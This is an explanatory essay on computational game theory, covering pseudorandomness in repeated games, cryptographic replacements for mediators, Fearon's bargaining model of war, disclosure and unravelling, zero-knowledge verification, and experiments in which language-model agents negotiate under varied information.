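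Two players can cooperate in every round except the last, toss a coin for the last one, and punish any earlier cheating until the game ends. A player who cheats gains 3 immediately but then gets at most −3 in the final round, instead of an average of 0, so cheating brings no net gain. Each player needs only one random bit in total, even if the game lasts a million rounds. Both players are completely predictable until the last round, but this doesn't harm them, because each cooperates in the expectation that the other will.

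In another of their variants, each player has a safe move that guarantees a payoff of 0 whatever the other does. Every equilibrium of the repeated game still requires one random bit per round from each player, and its payoff is also 0. A player with no random bits can make the safe move every round and do just as well. An equilibrium can therefore require far more random bits than an agent needs to protect itself.

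### Trading running time for random bits

Budinich and Fortnow also proved that two players with unequal computing power can be in approximate equilibrium. The slower player has n^δ random bits and can take at most nᵏ steps, where k is fixed but large enough for it to run a cryptographic generator. The faster player can take any polynomial number of steps but has only M log n random bits, for some constant M. For any fixed ε > 0, once n is large enough, the two can play strategies such that neither would gain more than ε by switching to another. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size.

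The slower player uses an ordinary cryptographic generator, which no polynomial-time opponent can predict. The faster player uses a generator that takes longer to run than the opponents it is meant to fool, and its seeds are so short that someone could list them all. If n is a million and M is 10, the seed has about 200 bits and there are n¹⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible seeds. The slower player doesn't have time to try them all, because the theorem requires M to be larger than k by a certain factor.

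The stronger agent can save random bits, but the weaker one can't do the same. If the weaker agent had only M log n random bits, the stronger one could list all nᴹ seeds in polynomial time and win by betting with the majority. The weaker agent's seed therefore has to grow faster than any multiple of log n, but the agent doesn't have to match its opponent's speed. This holds only if the stronger agent's running time is polynomial in the number of rounds. Against an opponent with no limit on running time, the weaker agent needs one random bit per round.

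### Replacing a mediator

Cryptography can also give players payoffs that they could not reach by acting separately. In the game of chicken, each player either yields or dares. Dodis and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player yields | Second player dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First player yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **First player dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

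The game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other yields. In a third, each player tosses their own coin to decide whether to dare, and they average only 2½ each because they crash a quarter of the time. Tossing one public coin to decide who dares raises each player's average to 3.

A trusted mediator can do better still. It picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability one third, and privately tells each player its own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, and gets 5 by obeying. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so it expects 2½ whether or not it obeys and has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 3⅓. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Hubáček and Yeo point out that it is easy to compute but awkward to use in practice, because it needs a trusted device.

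Two players with unlimited computing power can't replace the mediator just by talking beforehand. Imre Bárány proved that talk gets them only mixtures of ordinary Nash equilibria, which in chicken means an average of at most 3 each if they share equally. Dodis and colleagues proved that efficient players can replace it if secure two-party protocols exist. Their own protocol works roughly as follows:

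1. The first player writes down the three pairs of moves, shuffles them, encrypts every move separately and sends the list.
2. The second player picks one pair at random. It re-encrypts the first player's move from that pair, so that the first player can't tell where on the list it came from, and sends it back.
3. The first player decrypts its own move. It then opens the encryptions of all the second player's moves, and the second player reads the one in the pair it picked.

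The players also prove, without revealing their secrets, that they carried out the first two steps honestly. The second player can see that its own possible moves are two yields and a dare. If it picked a yield, it can't tell whether the first player's move in that pair is a yield or a dare. If either player quits or cheats, the other dares, which leaves that player with at most 1. Even a player told to yield expects 2½, so it is better off continuing.

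The theorem assumes that both players are efficient. If the stronger agent is the second player and can break the encryption, it knows both moves. When both players are supposed to yield, it dares instead and gets 5 rather than 4. Its average rises to 3⅔ and the weaker agent's falls to 2⅓, which is less than the weaker agent would get if both tossed coins.

The weaker agent should therefore take the second player's role. Dodis and colleagues note that the second player's secrecy is information-theoretic, because the re-encrypted move looks the same wherever it came from. The first player already holds the key, so it would learn nothing new by breaking the encryption. This protects the weaker agent's move, but nobody has proved the full equilibrium theorem for a first player with unlimited computing power.

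### Threats that no one would carry out

A punishment deters cheating only if the other player would carry it out. Gradwohl and colleagues add a rule to the permutation game to show that a computational Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Each player gains 2 points if both send the string 0, and each loses 2 if only one does. Random play that avoids 0 is still a computational Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched to 0 alone would lose 2. But if the weaker agent did send 0, the stronger one would send it too, so the weaker agent should send 0 and collect 2 points instead of 1.

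Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring each player to choose its best move after every possible history. Efficient players can't meet this standard. After the weaker agent has published f(x), some very short program prints the right x and does better than any honest strategy, although nobody knows which program it is. Gradwohl and colleagues instead require that neither player faces an empty threat. They show that matching pennies played over the telephone with a commitment, as in Blum's coin flip, has an equilibrium that meets this requirement.

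Some mediators can't be replaced by a protocol without empty threats. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that a protocol can replace a mediator without such threats exactly when each player, whatever move it is advised to make, then expects at least as much as in its own worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets this condition, because a player told to yield expects 2½ and would get 1 in its worst equilibrium.

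They also constructed infinitely many games that fail it. Suppose a mediator gives a player 10 points on average but sometimes recommends a move worth only 6, and the game's only Nash equilibrium gives 8. A player who receives the bad recommendation gains 2 points by quitting, because the other player can't credibly threaten anything worse than the equilibrium. Both players would have preferred to keep the mediator, but no protocol lets them rely on each other to finish.

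The assumptions differ too. One-way functions are enough to let players choose among Nash equilibria by tossing a fair coin, as when the players in chicken settle for 3 each. To get every payoff beyond such mixtures, players need oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen compare this gap to the one between Impagliazzo's Minicrypt and Cryptomania. If new mathematics broke public-key cryptography but not one-way functions, players of chicken could still toss a fair coin for 3 each but would probably lose the extra third of a point.

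### Coordinating a punishment in secret

Two weaker agents may restrain a stronger one if they can act together without it knowing what they will do. Suppose that in each round all three show heads or tails, and the weaker pair punish the stronger agent only if they both show the face it doesn't. If the pair toss separate coins, this happens a quarter of the time. If they share a secret coin, it happens half the time, but it never happens if the stronger agent can predict the coin.

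*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) uses such secret coordination to find equilibria of endlessly repeated games. By the folk theorem, these games have many equilibria, because players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome by threatening to punish whoever departs from it. But earlier work by Christian Borgs and colleagues had suggested that finding even an approximate equilibrium could be intractable with three or more players. Halpern, Pass and Seeman showed that an efficient algorithm can find one if public-key encryption exists and the players are efficient programs with some memory.

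In their equilibrium, the players repeat an agreed sequence of moves until one of them deviates. The others then use public-key encryption to exchange a random seed. They have no separate channel, so they encode the encrypted messages in their moves, which the deviator can see. From then on, they feed the seed into a pseudorandom function to coordinate the punishment.

The result also extends to a stricter equilibrium in which players want to carry out the punishments. The difficulty is again that, for every public key, some program has the matching secret key built in. The solution is to change keys often enough that knowing any one key would gain a player very little.

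This equilibrium fails if the cheat can break public-key encryption, because the cheat sees every message and can recover the seed. The two weaker agents in the example would then do better to toss separate coins, which succeeds a quarter of the time against any opponent. If they had shared a seed privately before the game, they would depend only on the security of the pseudorandom function.

### When computation has a price

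In the models so far, computation carries no penalty up to some limit, or the only penalty is lost time. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2010) lets any aspect of computation, including running time, memory and randomness, reduce a player's payoff. In one example, a player earns $2 for saying correctly whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for not answering. Under classical theory, the player should work out the answer. But if working it out reduces the payoff by more than the extra $1 for a correct answer, a sensible player takes the $1 for not answering.

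When computation lowers a player's payoff, some games have no Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Pass take rock-paper-scissors and deduct 1 point for a fixed choice and 2 points for a random one. A player who randomises could reduce the penalty by a point by always making whichever single move does best against the opponent, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one of them would do better by changing, so that isn't an equilibrium either. Halpern and Pass also state that if randomising carries no extra penalty, every finite game of this kind with computable payoffs has an equilibrium.

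Rock-paper-scissors has no exact equilibrium if randomising carries any larger penalty than making a fixed choice, as long as the three fixed choices carry the same penalty. But if the extra penalty were only a thousandth of a point, two players who randomised evenly could each gain at most that much by changing strategy, so the weaker agent would still be almost perfectly protected.

In other games, extra computing power decides the outcome. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2018) describes a game in which two players get the same series of one-way-function puzzles, each harder than the last, and whoever solves more is rewarded. For example, there might be ten puzzles, with secrets of 10, 20, 30 bits and so on up to 100. If the players can only try every possibility, each puzzle takes about a thousand times as long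 as the one before, so a player who is a million times faster can solve about two more puzzles.

If the one-way function is exponentially hard, this game has no equilibrium among polynomial-time players, because a player can always win by using more computing time. Halpern, Pass and Reichman call this a "computational arms race" and compare it to Bitcoin mining. The hardness that protects a weaker agent in matching pennies puts it at a disadvantage in this race, and being unpredictable doesn't help it because its opponent wins by solving more puzzles, not by guessing its moves.

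### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

In a computational Nash equilibrium, negligible gains don't count as a reason to deviate, but a negligible chance of winning can still be worth a lot if the prize is large enough. Suppose an attempt to guess a 128-bit key costs a penny and succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the prize is 2¹³⁰ pennies. Each attempt gains 3 pennies on average, so a player who cares only about the average should keep guessing. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) shows that such tiny chances can disrupt ordinary equilibria. In one of its examples, bidders in an auction should bid truthfully if the cryptography is perfect, but not if they have a tiny chance of breaking it.

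A pseudo-Nash equilibrium uses a different test. It compares the average payoff from playing the current strategy many times with the average payoff from playing an alternative many times. The current strategy passes if no efficient alternative is noticeably more likely to come out ahead. The number of plays must be polynomial in the security parameter, so a player who tries guessing will almost certainly never guess correctly. In the example, the player would see only a loss of a penny per attempt.

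For ordinary games with fixed, bounded payoffs, the new definition agrees exactly with Nash's. Psomas and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium worked out assuming perfect cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography is used. A game theorist can therefore treat a commitment as unbreakable and leave its security to cryptographers. The theorem covers schemes that rest on hardness assumptions or secure hardware, but not those that need most participants to be honest, because self-interested players may choose not to be.

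The theorem still requires efficient players, so it doesn't protect the weaker agent against an opponent that can break the scheme. It also doesn't stop an opponent that wants to gamble on a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance. The weaker agent can make that gamble almost worthless by using a longer key. With 256 bits, each attempt at the same prize would be worth 2⁻¹²⁶ of a penny on average.

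## Whether hidden information that survives still leads to conflict

In the cases so far, keeping a secret has only helped the weaker agent. But in a dispute that either side can settle by fighting, a secret that survives every attempt to uncover it can leave both sides worse off. Fearon (1995) gives the standard argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting destroys something of value, so two parties who could foresee the result would both gain by agreeing to a similar division in advance. Fearon sets out to explain why they sometimes fail to agree.

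Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Either party can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both would rather accept any split that gives each at least $31 than fight. In general, if the prize is worth 1, the first party wins with probability p, and the costs are c₁ and c₂, both sides do better with any division that gives the first party between p − c₁ and p + c₂ than by fighting. Fearon proves that such divisions always exist if the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling.

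The two parties may still fail to find one of these divisions. Each has private information about its own strength and the losses it would accept. Each also has a reason to misstate this information, because an agent that seems stronger gets a better offer.

### One offer to an opponent of unknown strength

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The weaker agent wins with probability 0.5 if it is well armed and 0.2 if it is poorly armed. The two cases are equally likely, and only the weaker agent knows which is true. The stronger agent makes a single offer, and they fight if the weaker agent refuses. Fighting is worth 0.4 to a well-armed agent and 0.1 to a poorly armed one, so each accepts any offer of at least that much.

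| Stronger agent's offer | Its gain if the other is poorly armed | Its gain if the other is well armed | Its average gain | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4, after a war | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.4, knowing which is needed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

Without the secret, the stronger agent offers 0.1 and accepts an even chance of war. This is rational because the safe offer would give it less on average. Fearon proves more generally that if the side making the demand can't learn the other's secret and doesn't fear the costs of war too much, its best demand usually carries some risk of war. In the example, the stronger agent would switch to the safe offer if fighting cost each side more than 0.15.

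Extra computing power doesn't change the stronger agent's offer if the weaker agent has encrypted its records soundly and left no other evidence. The stronger agent would offer 0.4 only if it thought its opponent was more than 60 per cent likely to be well armed, and efficient analysis of the encrypted records can shift its estimate only negligibly from 50 per cent. But if purchases, movements or past habits let it judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, it can offer 0.4 whenever they suggest a well-armed opponent. The chance of war then falls to 10 per cent, and the stronger agent's average payoff rises to 0.70.

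The weaker agent can't solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a poorly armed agent would say the same. Fearon proves that statements a side can make without giving anything up change neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war, unless the other side chooses its demands at random. Mobilising troops can be convincing because a weak state would hesitate to do it, but such signals often work by creating a real risk of war.

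Explaining one's strength may also reduce it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims without evidence, and explaining convincingly how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

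### Why silence can give an agent away

The opposing argument is that cryptography can also help agents prove what their secrets are, which might end the secrecy without anyone breaking a cipher. It draws on a result economists call unravelling, from two 1981 papers: Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

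Suppose a seller's product is worth 10, 20, 30 or 40, each equally likely, and the seller can prove its value at no cost. If no seller proved anything, buyers would pay the average, 25. Sellers whose products are worth 30 or 40 would do better to prove it, so the remaining products would be worth only 15 on average. A seller whose product is worth 20 would then prove that too, and buyers would know that any seller who proved nothing had a product worth 10. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

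Unravelling stops early if a seller might be silent only because they have no proof. If half of all sellers cannot prove what their product is worth, buyers pay about 21.7 for an unproved product, and sellers of products worth 10 or 20 stay silent even when they have proof. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites earlier models of this exception and of another in which disclosure is costly.

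In the bargaining example, unravelling may never start. A well-armed agent that proves its strength gets an offer of 0.4, which is exactly what fighting is worth to it. Peace saves 0.2, and the stronger agent keeps all of it. If giving the proof had any downside at all for the well-armed agent, it would stay silent, and half of these disputes would still end in war.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

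Disclosure can also reveal more than an agent wants to show. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from earlier work on war, a country has a weak point in one of two places. Its opponent would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while both are equally likely. Inspectors who came to assess the country's army would also see the weak point, and the opponent would then know where to attack. If a successful sneak attack would reduce a well-armed country's payoff by 0.15, admitting inspectors and accepting an offer of 0.4 would leave it with 0.25, so it would rather fight, for an expected payoff of 0.4.

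A zero-knowledge proof could show that the army is strong without revealing its weak point. Such proofs are already fast for simple facts about numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit without disclosing the amount.

The system uses Pedersen's commitments. In the earlier example with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the sender committed to 5 by sending 16. To prove that the number is at least 2, the sender first divides 16 by 2², which anyone can check. The result, 4, is a commitment to 5 − 2 = 3. The sender then commits to each binary digit of this difference and proves that every digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which. With large enough primes, a negative difference can't pass this test, because it would need far more digits than the proof allows. In Gopalakrishna's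 system, a more compact proof about 32-bit numbers takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check.

Physical objects need a different method. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston designed one for inspectors who have to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number:

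1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both.

If each bag holds 40 marbles and the last two buckets started with 713 each, Bob counts 753 twice. He learns that the bags match but almost nothing about how many marbles they hold. If Alice had rigged one pair of buckets, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair until last.

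In the real design, neutrons pass through the inspected warhead onto one bank of detectors and through a reference warhead onto another. Each detector and its counterpart in the other bank start from the same secret random number between 0 and 7, and each keeps only the remainder when its total is divided by 8. A detector that starts at 5 and records 4 neutrons therefore shows 1. Each reading on its own is completely random, so no amount of computing power can extract the warhead's design from it. If the warheads match, the two sets of readings differ only by statistical noise.

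In simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of other materials. The *Nature* version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also reports calculations in which the method distinguished altered objects well and revealed no other information.

### Giving a strong agent a reason to disclose

Private proofs make disclosure safer, but a well-armed agent still needs a reason to disclose. The stronger agent can provide one by promising 0.45 to any agent that proves it is well armed and 0.1 to any that doesn't. The well-armed agent then gains 0.05 by disclosing, the stronger agent averages 0.725 instead of 0.65, and there is no war. But once the stronger agent has seen the proof, it would rather offer 0.4, so the promise isn't credible unless something enforces it. A commitment scheme can't enforce it, because it only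 fixes a number in advance.

DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can bind themselves in this way. Each agent submits a device, such as a computer program, that examines the other's device before it discloses anything or acts. If the devices match, both agents disclose their private information and carry out the agreed bargain. If one agent submits a different device, the other punishes it and discloses nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided each agent, whatever its private information, expects to get at least as much as it could while being punished. These outcomes include peaceful settlements in the example with the weak point.

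Two honest agents might write their programs differently, so that the programs fail to match. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that each run the other to check whether it would disclose and cooperate. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which stops the two from simulating each other forever. With ε at 1 per cent, an agent can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff by cheating.

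An agent that shares its source code may give away the private information inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and commitment abilities their theorem needs. The stronger agent could also submit a program that the weaker one can't understand, so the weaker agent would have to insist on a program simple enough to check.

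### Facts that a proof does not reach

A proof about a number does not show where the number came from. An agent that owns 50 missiles can commit to the number 500 and correctly prove that it is more than 400. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limit than the time proofs take. The proposed remedy is a protected part of a chip that certifies which program read the number from the original records. Gopalakrishna tested this design with a simulated certifying authority. Even real hardware would certify only the program, not whether the data fed into it is true. The warhead protocol has the same problem. It shows only that two objects match, so inspectors need another way to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine.

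Resolve, the willingness to accept the losses of a fight, is harder to prove than the size of an arsenal, and it may not exist as a number anywhere in the agent's records. An AI agent could in principle prove that a particular model outputs "fight" when given a particular question, although Gopalakrishna reports that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes. The proof wouldn't show that the same model will be in control when the threat comes.

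*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves a limit on secret proofs about anything a verifier can examine only by asking one question at a time. Suppose someone wants to prove that a huge table has a row containing only zeros, without revealing which row. If there is no such row, they can cheat by picking any row, pretending it is all zeros, and otherwise following the honest procedure. The verifier can catch them only by looking at that row, but a proof that told an honest verifier where to look would reveal the secret, so the verifier has to search much of the table. The problem remains even if an opponent can challenge the claim. An agent's responses to every possible threat are like this table if outsiders can only test them one by one.

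Even complete and accurate data may not settle who would win. Fearon assumes that rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, and attributes any remaining disagreement to limited reasoning ability. We should expect such disagreements between a weaker and a much stronger reasoner. Suppose both study the same data, and the weaker agent puts its own chance of winning at 0.5 while the stronger one puts it at 0.2. If the weaker agent demands at least 0.4 and the stronger one offers at most 0.3, they fight even though neither is hiding anything.

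Cryptography could reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes short proofs that let an agent check a result without repeating the computation or trusting whoever ran it. The stronger agent could prove that it had run an agreed simulation of the war correctly. But Gabbay notes that a certificate can't show that the formal specification is the right one, so both agents would first have to agree on the simulation.

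A simpler proposal lets agents check whether a deal is possible before they negotiate. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), a buyer and a seller compute under encryption whether the buyer's highest price is at least the seller's lowest. In Fearon's model an acceptable bargain always exists, so the agents would learn nothing new from a "yes". An agent might also enter a false limit, because encryption doesn't verify the number.

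### When secrecy protects the weaker agent

If the weaker agent is equally likely to be well or poorly armed, secrecy doesn't improve its average result. It averages 0.25 either way, and the stronger agent bears the whole average loss from war. If the weaker agent is more likely to be well armed, secrecy protects it:

| Chance that the weaker agent is well armed | Offer it gets if its strength is secret | Chance of war with secrecy | Its average with secrecy | Its average without secrecy |
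|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

At 70 per cent, the stronger agent makes the safe offer to everyone, so secrecy doesn't lead to war, and a poorly armed agent gets 0.4 instead of 0.1. Secrecy protects that agent from extortion, because an opponent that knew how little it would accept could demand everything else.

This protection can disappear if weaker agents can prove their strength. If the stronger agent can commit to giving 0.45 to agents that prove they are well armed and 0.1 to all others, well-armed agents will provide the proof, and the stronger agent can infer that those who stay silent are poorly armed. The stronger agent's average rises from 0.60 to 0.655. A poorly armed agent falls back to 0.1 even though nobody has broken its encryption.

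Partial disclosure can serve the weaker agent better than either secrecy or full disclosure. In the earlier case, the weaker agent is equally likely to be well or poorly armed. Suppose that before learning which it is, it agrees to an inspection that passes every well-armed agent and a random selection of just under two thirds of poorly armed ones. An agent that passes is slightly more than 60 per cent likely to be well armed, so the stronger agent offers it 0.4. An agent that fails gets 0.1. The two sides never fight, and the weaker agent gets almost 0.35 on average.

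*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, where full disclosure would let the other side hold the informed agent to the least it would accept. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, voluntary disclosure can give the agent nearly the same payoffs as a disclosure rule fixed in advance. But some equilibria leave the agent worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose.

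### War without secrets

Even if agents could prove everything, they might still fight because they can't commit to keeping a bargain. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war, and it may matter most when one side is quickly growing stronger. Suppose a prize yields 1 each year, both sides value each year's yield 10 per cent less than the previous year's, and the winner of a war keeps the prize forever. The weaker agent has an even chance of winning today, but next year its chance will fall permanently to 20 per cent. War would reduce its payoff by 1.

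Fighting today is worth 4 to the weaker agent, because an even chance of a prize worth 10 in total is worth 5 before the losses from fighting. This year, the stronger agent can offer at most the whole year's yield of 1. From next year, it will leave the weaker agent only 0.1 a year, just enough to make fighting unattractive at the new odds. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the weaker agent, so it attacks now. Both sides would prefer a fair permanent division, but the stronger agent can't credibly promise to keep to one after its position improves. Disclosure can't remove this incentive, because the weaker agent already knows what will happen.

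### Theorems, modelling choices and experiments

Given Fearon's assumptions, it is a theorem that some bargains are better for both sides than war. Unravelling and the result on conditional disclosure are also theorems, as is the result that announcements are useless in Fearon's model if making them doesn't directly affect payoffs. The 50 per cent chance of war depends on modelling choices, mainly on letting the stronger agent make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the weaker agent made the only offer instead, in one equilibrium it would demand 0.45 whether it was well or poorly armed. The stronger agent would accept the remaining 0.55, because fighting an opponent of unknown strength is worth only that much to it on average.

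*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with AI agents. Ten leading language models bargained over a price, traded resources and took part in auctions, while the experimenters varied how much each agent knew about the other's private values. In the price bargaining, the agents learned either the exact values on both sides or only that a mutually profitable price existed.

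With four messages per negotiation, giving GPT-5.1 agents exact values raised their rate of agreement from 70 to 93.3 per cent. This fits Fearon's argument that private information prevents bargains, and the 30 per cent failure rate without exact values shows that knowing a deal is possible may not be enough to reach one. But the agreements became much less equal. Their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an even split scores 1 and a 94-to-6 split scores about 0.24. When the first agent could make only one offer, GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 97.3 per cent of the gains with full information, up from 68.8 per cent without it. This matches Fearon's model, in which an informed party making a final offer takes nearly everything.

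With six messages, exact values improved the overall bargaining score for seven of the ten models. In the auctions, exact values led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, and Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64.1 per cent of the possible gains instead of 94.6. Giving exact values to a mediator rather than to the traders produced nearly the best possible trades. The encrypted protocols that can replace a mediator in games such as chicken might achieve the same result without a trusted third party.

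None of these experiments let the agents fight, and an agent that failed to agree gained nothing. Erdogan and colleagues also put the true values into the agents' instructions, so the agents never had to decide whether to offer or believe a cryptographic proof.
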